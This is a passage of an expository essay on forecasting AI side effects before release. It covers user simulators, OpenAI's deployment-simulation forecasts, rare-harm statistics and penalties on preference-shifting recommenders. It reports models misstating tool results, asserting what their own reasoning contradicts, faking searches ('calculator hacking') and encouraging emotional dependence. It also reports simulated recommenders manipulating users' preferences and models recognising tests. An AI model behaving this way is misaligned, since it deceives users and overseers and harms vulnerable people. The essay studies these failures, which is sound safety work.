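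Models trained on records of human behaviour can predict some choices very well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Binz and colleagues, introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments with over 60,000 participants. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than psychologists' existing models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments whose story or structure the researchers had changed. These results are good evidence that one model can capture patterns in human choices across many tasks. But most of the experiments, like Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, offered only a few fixed options within a short session.

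In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on a short-video platform's logs. It reads a user's last 150 videos and reactions and predicts whether the user will like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on another video. The researchers then froze the simulator and used its predictions as the reward for training a small recommender. Unlike the logs, which show only how a user reacted to the video they saw, the simulator can compare several videos for the same user at the same moment.

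Li and colleagues report that the simulator's predictions carried over from Chinese videos to English reviews of books, films and local businesses, and that the small recommender matched or beat much larger models. They tested whether the recommender could pick out the item a user had preferred in existing data, but did not show its recommendations to people. The log has no reactions to videos a user never saw, so it can't be used to check predictions about them. The simulated user changes only when new reactions are added to the record, and the researchers did not test whether this matches how people's tastes change over months with a new recommender.

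Giving a simulator more information about the individual user may also help. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues, which found that simulators given a profile of the user agreed better with people's ratings of an assistant.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation avoids the hardest part of user simulation by not inventing any users. Williams and Carroll, two of the researchers behind the feedback-gaming experiments, later worked on it at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

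1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a list of unwanted behaviours and a set of instructions for recognising each one. Count how often each occurs in the new replies, and use this rate as the forecast.
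5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study assistant's developers could test next month's version on the homework questions students asked last month and count the wrong explanations, so they wouldn't have to guess what students ask.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task, and used another language model to judge whether each reply showed them. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

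Basing tests on real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell real use from tests, classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all traditional tests as tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often requests for help with school assignments.

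### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies might have been forecast at 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. A forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model would get much of this pattern right. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this forecast of no change, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

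Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test. When the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Only 13 of these changes involved behaviours that both methods covered. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly (92%) and the existing test 7 (54%). In three of its six failures, the existing test had found no misbehaviour by either model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

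For GPT-5.4, the researchers had also planned to test whether the simulation forecasts rates better than an assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N* for a behaviour that occurs in *K* of *N* replies and has a forecast rate of *p*. A lower score means the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption, so it failed the test (p-value = 0.66).

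The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| States as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Pretends to search while using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
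| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. Misstatements about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while an assumption of no change would have missed the increase. The second row hurt the average score most. The simulation predicted that the false statements in that row would fall by half, but they became more common.

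The largest error is in the third row, for a behaviour OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed more. It was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most for a decision about release. But developers learn only after release which behaviours have changed, so they cannot know beforehand when to prefer the simulation.

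The team also made some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in their comparisons, and each correction made the simulation look worse. It still forecast rates better than the existing test (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this result as confirmation because they had seen the outcomes by then.

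The search for unknown problems has been tested less. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases. When they later ran the search on a simulation of that release, it found the problem. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the search found nothing new. If the search catches every problem that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out any new misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption is weak, because it consists of one success with a fairly common problem.

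### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after release, or because the test did not run the model as the real product does. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time in the same test environment, but on conversations from its own release. Any difference between this run and the original forecast comes from the conversations, while any difference from GPT-5.4's real replies comes from the test environment.

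Suppose the new study assistant gives wrong explanations in 40 of every 100,000 replies after release. When the developers rerun it on the same students' conversations in the test environment, they find 20, so the environment halves the rate. Their original forecast, based on last term's conversations, was 30, so using those conversations instead of the new ones raised the rate by half. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast wrong by a factor of 1.33. Fixing the environment alone would double the forecast to 60, which is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

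For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test software differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected the difference. This is good news for the method, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will change.

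For mispredicted side effects, the error from changed conversations is the more interesting one because it includes any effect that GPT-5.4's users had on its behaviour by asking different questions. It also includes the effects of school holidays, news and other events in the meantime. OpenAI names users adapting to a new model's abilities as a major concern. The error was moderate here, but the researchers measured GPT-5.4's rates only from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, and habits may take longer to form. The rate of the typical behaviour also varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Using the most recent conversations should therefore make forecasts more accurate.

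Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. At first, a second model could tell the real record from the simulated one nearly nine times in ten. It did no better than chance once the simulator could see the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. But the simulator and the second model were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they might overlook the same flaws.

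Researchers outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

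OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, includes a section of such forecasts. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those were coding tasks for OpenAI's own staff, so we can learn little from them about how Astra affects the people who talk to it.

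### A forecast of replies, not of people

Deployment simulation grades one reply after a fixed conversation history and doesn't include any later messages from the student. It can forecast how often the study assistant will give a full solution. But even if its forecasts were exactly right for every behaviour on the list, developers would not know whether students would practise less as a result, or how a term with the assistant would affect their skills.

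Two of the 20 behaviours, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, are closer than the rest to effects on people, but they still describe only what the model writes. A user can ignore a reply that encourages dependence, or become dependent on ordinary replies. The simulation forecast slightly lower rates of both behaviours than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates rose, by a factor of 2.5 for encouraging emotional dependence. Assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate for both.

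A simulation can be extended to several turns, so that the user responds to the new model and the new model responds again. Williams and colleagues report that this brought no meaningful improvement to their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no details. OpenAI says that more turns may still be important for making the simulation realistic. The result also applies only to estimates of how often the model misbehaves in a single reply. Later turns could add little to those estimates and still greatly affect what the user comes to believe.

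Simulating more turns also requires a user simulator to write the user's next message. If it behaved like the simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study, a simulated student who got a confusing explanation would politely try another approach, while a real student might complain or give up.

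## Why does some risk remain after better simulation?

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a harmful action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it. It can make these mistakes in a simulation without hurting anyone, but *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) says that "simulating humans accurately is infeasible for many tasks", and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. People change their strategy when they interact with an AI system. A simulation would have to reproduce their strategic reasoning to predict these changes, and building a program that can do this is a major open problem in AI.

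Language models have weakened this argument. They can discuss strategy and play a character for a whole conversation, and Centaur predicted many of the choices people make in psychology experiments. But a program that can reason about strategy does not necessarily reason as a particular student would. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested whether language models reproduce a known paradox, in which people disclose more about themselves when they have explicit control. Some of the simulated users disclosed less. The paper recommends such simulations for generating hypotheses, but not for estimating the size of an effect.

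Failures of today's simulators can support the claim that no simulation now available before release closes the gap between what developers forecast and what happens after release. The stronger claim, that no simulation could ever close this gap, needs an argument that applies to any possible simulator.

### Small errors can add up

Suppose a simulator of students makes a small error at each step, putting at most a share *ε* of the probability on the wrong next state. The simulation starts from the student's real state, so its forecast of the first reward is exact. At the second step, at most *ε* of the probability is in the wrong place, at the third at most 2*ε*, and so on. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator scores every state correctly, the error in total reward over *H* steps is at most

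*ε* + 2*ε* + … + (*H* − 1)*ε* = *εH*(*H* − 1)/2.

This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. With *ε* = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and at most 49.5 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps. The actual error may be smaller, and the limit is loose over long periods. Over 1,000 steps the formula gives 4,995, although the total reward cannot exceed 1,000.

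*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the exact worst case. If a simulator misplaces at most a fraction *ε* of the probability at each step, at least (1 − *ε*)^*t* of the probability is still in the right place after *t* steps, because the same probability cannot be misplaced twice. Adding up the largest possible errors over *H* steps gives a total of *H* − (1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*)/*ε*.

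| Steps | Standard limit, *ε* = 0.01 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The exact worst case is still bad, but only an unusual kind of mistake produces it. In an example adapted from their proof, real students never leave the study assistant and approve of every reply, but each simulated student has a 1% chance of leaving for good after each reply. Over 100 replies, each real student approves 100 times, while the simulator predicts an average of 63.4 approvals. If simulated students who leave have a 20% chance of returning at each later step, the prediction rises to 95.5, even though the simulator still makes the same 1% error about who leaves.

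Errors therefore add up less when something corrects them. A simulated misunderstanding may do little damage if the student would clear it up in her next message. But reliance can make errors grow. In the earlier example, one stray full answer led to a steady rise in a student's reliance.

Researchers often limit the accumulation of errors by simulating only a few steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that they commonly simulate fewer than about ten because the error grows quadratically with the number of steps. Another approach, in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), is to predict the final outcome directly, which leaves no intermediate steps where errors can accumulate. The study assistant's developers could try to predict exam results from the first week's conversations. But they would need records of students who had used an assistant for a whole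 term, and before release they could have such records only for earlier versions.

### Rare harms escape the sample

Some harms are too rare for a test to find reliably. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures in that time.

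If a test finds no cases in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no cases at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. A million conversations without a failure would still allow a rate of up to about three failures per million, which is 30 times the rate in the example. The developers would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 10 million.

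The same paper advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. If the study assistant's automatic grader catches only half of the failures, finding none is still consistent with a failure rate of 6/*n*. Mistakes like the grader's are a particular problem for side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that random errors in classifying patients tend to hide a drug's adverse effects. These errors are more likely in studies of safety than in studies of benefits, because researchers may define harms less precisely at the start.

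The strength of the evidence also depends on how many people the researchers studied, and for how long. A million conversations might come from only 1,000 students. If a harm takes a whole term to develop, the researchers have only 1,000 trials, and finding no cases would still allow a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 students in every million. If the conversations cover only a week, they provide almost no evidence about such a harm.

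There are better ways to find failures in the model's own replies than waiting for them to occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

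They then used *importance sampling* to estimate such rates with fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 answers on average, and the altered model gives it once in 10. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. However, innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

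In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst request in a larger set will be. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of dangerous misuse for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test.

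Neither method works for people's reactions, because nobody can ask a student the same question 10,000 times or calculate the exact probability of each thing she might do.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the simulation's limits. This does not account for failures the simulation never produces, because their simulated rate is zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

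### Old data do not show responses to a new policy

A larger sample of conversations also does not help if nobody in it experienced the policy that the developers want to test. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop that keeps ordering the same amount of stock and sells out. Its records do not show whether customers would have bought more. The researchers prove that if nobody ever tries an action in some situation, its average result there cannot be identified from the records, however long, without further assumptions.

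Even a simulator that was fully accurate when developers built it can fail in this way. Suppose full solutions get 70% approval and hints 60%, so the simulator recommends solutions. Each week, the solutions teach students a little more, which makes hints easier to use, and the approval hints would get rises by one percentage point. The developers update the simulator every week from the ratings, but they see no change because approval of solutions stays at 70% and they collect no ratings of hints.

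After ten weeks, hints get as much approval as solutions. In a 30-week course, the best fixed plan is to give solutions for 20 weeks and then hints, which by then get 80% approval. By staying with solutions, the developers lose ten points of approval a week for the last ten weeks. In a 50-week course, they should switch after 30 weeks, and by not switching they lose 20 points a week for the last 20 weeks, four times as much in total. This example comes from a proof by Parikh and colleagues that the loss can grow with the square of the time remaining after the two options become equally good, however often the operator updates the simulator.

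They built this case to show what can go wrong, and they ran their tests on simulated vending machines, not people. But the case explains why a simulator that fits last month's conversations perfectly may be wrong about a new version of the assistant. Someone has to try the untested option to find out, and if nothing has changed, it may give worse results than the current one.

A good theory can sometimes replace the missing data. Suppose the developers know that one kind of student approves of solutions 80% of the time and hints 40%, while the only other kind approves of solutions 60% of the time and hints 80%. If solutions get 70% approval overall, half the students must be of each kind, so the developers can predict 60% approval for hints without giving any. But if both kinds approved of solutions 70% of the time, the developers could not work out the mix from the ratings, and approval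 of hints could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Parikh and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which gives the conditions under which data on the actions already tried are enough to predict the outcomes of the others.

When data about a new policy are missing, a simulator must get its predictions from another source, such as a theory of learning or the general knowledge in a language model. The missing data therefore do not prove the strong claim. But the developers have to check that other source, and data from the old policy may not reveal its mistakes.

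### People keep adapting after release

People change how they use a model even when the model stays fixed, and one experiment measured how much of a new model's effect depends on this. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that used GPT-4 to rewrite their prompts. Participants did not know which one they were using.

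People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the newer model. Deployment simulation relies on a similar replay, and in this experiment it would have missed about half of the change within 25 minutes of use.

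The share will differ for other tasks. Participants were competing for a bonus, so they had a strong reason to adapt, and the researchers measured the quality of pictures, not harm. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, changes in users' conversations caused only moderate errors. But the picture experiment suggests that a language model may not substitute well for people's adaptation, since GPT-4's automatic rewriting removed 58% of the improvement.

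People also pick up a system's language. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) found that users of Midjourney, another image generator, used more "magic words" as they revised their prompts. These words add no content but seem to get better pictures. The users also repeated words more often, and their prompts became easier for a language model to predict. A simulator trained only on people's first attempts would miss these habits.

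Adaptation is harder to forecast when people learn from one another. One student may find a wording that gets full solutions from an assistant that usually gives hints, and by the next day the whole class may be using that wording. Most of the simulators described so far treat each user separately. Parikh and colleagues similarly assume that what happens to one unit does not affect another, and they note that this assumption cannot be checked from the records.

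Developers could simulate a whole class, with friendships, a teacher and rumours about the assistant, but they would need to know how strong each influence is. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to fit to any particular one. Some influences also arise only after the developers make their forecast. For example, a rival assistant may appear in the middle of term, or the exam board may change its rules. Developers can simulate such events if somebody thinks of them, but they cannot tell from past data which ones will happen.

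### How accurate does a forecast need to be?

Simulation is still useful despite these limits. Many of its errors, including most of the largest ones in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, are ordinary engineering faults. Simulation can also find such faults in the agent itself. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the financial company Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before they serve real ones. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests found failed calls to software tools and a faulty server configuration, which the company could fix before release. Nubank says the value of the simulations lies in helping with development decisions, "not in perfectly reproducing production", and it still tests agents with real customers.

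A rough forecast may be enough for a decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that the option with the best forecast is the best option whenever the best option's true lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest forecasting error. If forecasts of students' exam scores are never wrong by more than 5 points, developers will correctly choose a version that is better by 11. But this guarantee depends on a limit to the error, and nobody knows that limit for long-term effects. The guarantee also applies only to the outcome being forecast, so a good forecast of approval can lead to the wrong choice if the developers care about what students learn.

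Mistakes may also do little harm. When unsold orders cost little in Parikh and colleagues' vending-machine simulations, no strategy improved on the original simulator's policy by more than a few per cent. Similarly, a student can ask again if the study assistant gives a clumsy hint, but the damage is much harder to undo if she stops practising for a year.

Engineers also rely on imperfect simulations of physical systems. *SimVerity* (2026) compared an agent's success in simulation with its success in controlling real lights. The researchers fixed a profile of the simulation's risks before the physical tests, and it predicted the simulation's blind spots better than a simple baseline in all eleven sessions. Developers can therefore plan for a simulator's errors if they know where to expect them. However, the test covered only a few devices, and the paper presents the profile as an estimate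 of risk, not a certification. Lights also do not change their behavior in response to the agent that controls them, as people can.

Finally, developers can use feedback after release to correct for a wrong forecast, if they measure the harm and can reverse it in time. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at the right temperature without an accurate model of the house, because it keeps measuring the temperature. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users noticed the flattery and complained. But students who are slowly losing a skill may not notice, and so may not complain, until the exam.

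### Which errors shrink with effort?

More work before release reduces some errors much more than others.

| Source of error | What reduces it before release | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the test environment | Engineering | Little, if developers can copy the real product closely |
| Errors that add up | More accurate steps, or direct prediction of the outcome | Effects that take longer to appear than any available record |
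| Rare harmful replies | More samples, importance sampling and extrapolation | Replies to requests unlike those in the test |
| Rare harm to people | Trials with more people over longer periods | Harms too rare or slow for the trial |
| Responses to a new policy | A well-tested theory, or a trial of the policy | Mistakes in the theory, and people unlike those in the trial |
| Adaptation after release | Long trials with whole groups | Reactions to later versions and unexpected events |

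Computing power and engineering can greatly improve the test environment and the model's replies. For effects on people, the most direct remedy in the table is a trial, which is not a simulation and exposes some people to the side effects first. A trial's length also limits what it can measure. A trial of one school year can't measure what happens in the second, and if the assistant retrains every week, the version at the end differs from the one students started with.

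The theorems here show what can go wrong with a given error per step, or with given data and no theory of how people respond. They do not rule out a future simulator that predicts people's responses well enough for every practical purpose. But if people's behaviour involves any chance, even a perfect simulator could give only the right probabilities and could not predict exactly what will happen.

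Side effects can still harm people even when developers have predicted their probability correctly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. An accurate estimate lets developers decide whether they can accept that risk or need to reduce it, but if they accept it, some people will still be harmed.

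The weak claim is well supported for lasting effects on people. It is less well supported for the model's own replies, because some forecasts of those are already accurate enough to be useful. To refute the claim for the study assistant, its developers would have to forecast before release how a year of use will change what students can do on their own, then compare the forecast with what happens. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a chat assistant.

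## What can be done about the risk that remains?

Developers who can't fully forecast how an agent will change people can still limit the harm. They can change the objective so that the agent gains less from influencing people, release each version to a small group first, and prepare to notice and reverse bad effects later. So far, the evidence for changing the objective comes only from simulations, and the case for careful releases rests mainly on statistics.

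### Penalising changes in people

A recommender can raise its ratings by giving people what they like or by changing what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a reward that gives less credit for changing people. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers each user's preferences and how they change.
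2. Use the network to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender and under a reference the developers trust.
3. Train the new recommender on the simulated users, with a penalty for moving their preferences away from the reference.

Let *u* be a user's current preferences, *v* the reference preferences they are compared with, and *x* the item she picks. How much she likes the item is *u*·*x*, and the penalty is *u*·*x* − *v*·*x*, which is large when she likes the item only because the recommender changed her. Carroll and colleagues use two versions of *v*, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random. In training, the reward adds up how much she likes each item according to *u* and both versions of *v*, weighted equally.

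The test used simulated users who became more predictable if their preferences moved in certain directions, which gave a far-sighted recommender an incentive to change their preferences. The table shows average scores over ten-step sessions for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
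| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender pleased its users most, but its choices were worth nothing when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, and it also reduced engagement by 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28). Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might not. The penalised recommender's high total is weak evidence that its users were better off, because the training maximised that total.

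Real developers would have to use the learned network instead of the true rules of how people change. In the simulation, the network ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage. It predicted a total of 7.17 for the far-sighted recommender that had trained on it without a penalty, when the true figure was 3.36. Its prediction for the penalised one was nearly right (15.15 instead of 15.52). The forecast was worst for the recommender developers most needed to be warned about, as one would expect if training exploits a simulator's errors.

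### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty reduces the agent's reward when it influences people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead remove what the agent gains from that influence. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

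One method uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's action affects other things and, eventually, the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use such a diagram to identify what an agent could have an incentive to control. If a path runs from the action through the person's beliefs to the reward, the agent may gain by changing those beliefs. A *path-specific objective* excludes the part of the reward that comes through this path.

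Let *a* be the action being considered, *d* a default action, and *Z*(*a*) and *Z*(*d*) the ways the person would develop after each. Ordinary training scores *a* by the expected reward from *a* and *Z*(*a*). The path-specific objective scores *a* by the expected reward from *a* and *Z*(*d*), as if the person had developed as they would have after *d*.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing gains nothing in that calculation, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path,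 so it still adapts to changes in the person's position even though it has no incentive to cause them.

Unlike rewarding only the next step, this would let the study assistant plan an explanation over ten messages, as long as the plan's reward did not depend on making the student more reliant.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as a legitimate goal. Interests changed more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

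The method is therefore safe only if the person is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The student's reliance on the study assistant is not stable in this sense. Even an assistant that ignores its effect on her reliance gives her answers when she already prefers them, which makes her more reliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is a serious requirement and hard to prove.

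The scores are also hard to calculate. Without further assumptions, experiments can identify only the effects one step ahead. Nobody can observe how a student would react after many full answers if her reliance had developed as though she had received hints. The developers would need a simulator, which would have all the weaknesses described earlier.

### Accounting for what people believe

The kitchen robot put the dishes back where people expected them because it earned extra reward based on how well the human could expect to do afterwards. Such a reward can also lead the robot to go out of its way to help. Klassen and colleagues suggest that developers who want the robot only to avoid harm could cap the extra reward at what the human could have expected at the start.

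The reward protects people's success, but not necessarily their knowledge. In another kitchen experiment, if the robot left a cupboard open, the human would see expired food inside, eat it and get sick. The robot with the extra reward took one more step to close the door, so the human stayed healthy and never learned that the food was there. That is harmless in a kitchen, but an assistant with the same reward could withhold true information whenever it predicted that the user would be better off without it.

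Klassen and colleagues also note that the reward does not penalise false beliefs directly. A student's false belief about physics would count only if it lowered her expected success at something the developers had included. The developers could calculate the extra reward only if they knew what she might be trying to do and how she would act on what she knows.

### Changed compared with what?

Every policy changes people somewhat, and a tutor is supposed to. To count the unwanted changes, developers need a *baseline*, which is a way they think the person could acceptably have developed. None of the obvious baselines suits the study assistant.

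If the baseline is the student as she was in September, everything she learns counts as a deviation. The cap in Klassen and colleagues' reward has a similar effect, since the assistant would earn nothing extra for leaving her better off than it found her. If the baseline is what she would have done without the assistant, the developers have to guess it.

Random replies are easier to define, and Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. But random replies also change people. In the reliance example, a student who starts at a reliance of 0.1 and gets answers and hints with equal probability moves towards 0.5, so a large rise counts as natural under this baseline.

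The penalised objective would then still favour answers. The table compares giving only answers with giving only hints, after reliance has settled.

| Judged by | Approval of answers | Approval of hints |
|---|---|---|
| The student as the assistant has made her | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The student at the start (reliance 0.1) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| The student after random replies (reliance 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
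| Total | 2.28 | 1.86 |

Only the student at the start prefers hints, and only slightly. If the developers dropped the random baseline, they would have to give her judgement nearly seven times the weight of the current student's for hints to come out ahead. This case is invented, but it shows that penalizing induced shifts does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

Path-specific objectives raise a similar problem. Teaching works by changing the student, so if the developers treat all of her mind as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for anything she learns. They would have to separate what she should learn, which they could test and reward, from the delicate parts, such as her reliance on the assistant and her interest in the subject. This is hard because a student who understands more may rightly lose interest in easy questions. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of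 what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from their baselines as a reason to investigate, and don't claim that the baselines define good development. For a tutor, investigating seems more realistic than applying an automatic penalty, since a person can look at what has changed and decide whether the change is learning.

### Releasing to a small group first

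Whatever the objective, developers can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by releasing a new version first to a small, randomly chosen group. They can also keep a *holdout group*, which keeps using the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Comparing the holdout group with everyone else separates the new version's effects from those of exams, holidays and news, which affect both groups.

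The usefulness of the comparison depends on which outcome it measures. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o compared ratings and usage, and both can improve while people are worse off. The study assistant's developers would need to test students directly, for example with monthly exercises done without help.

Rare harms require large groups. Suppose 1.0% of students give up a subject each term with the current assistant, and the new version would raise this to 1.2%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. With *p*₁ = 0.010 and *p*₂ = 0.012, the number of students needed in each group is about

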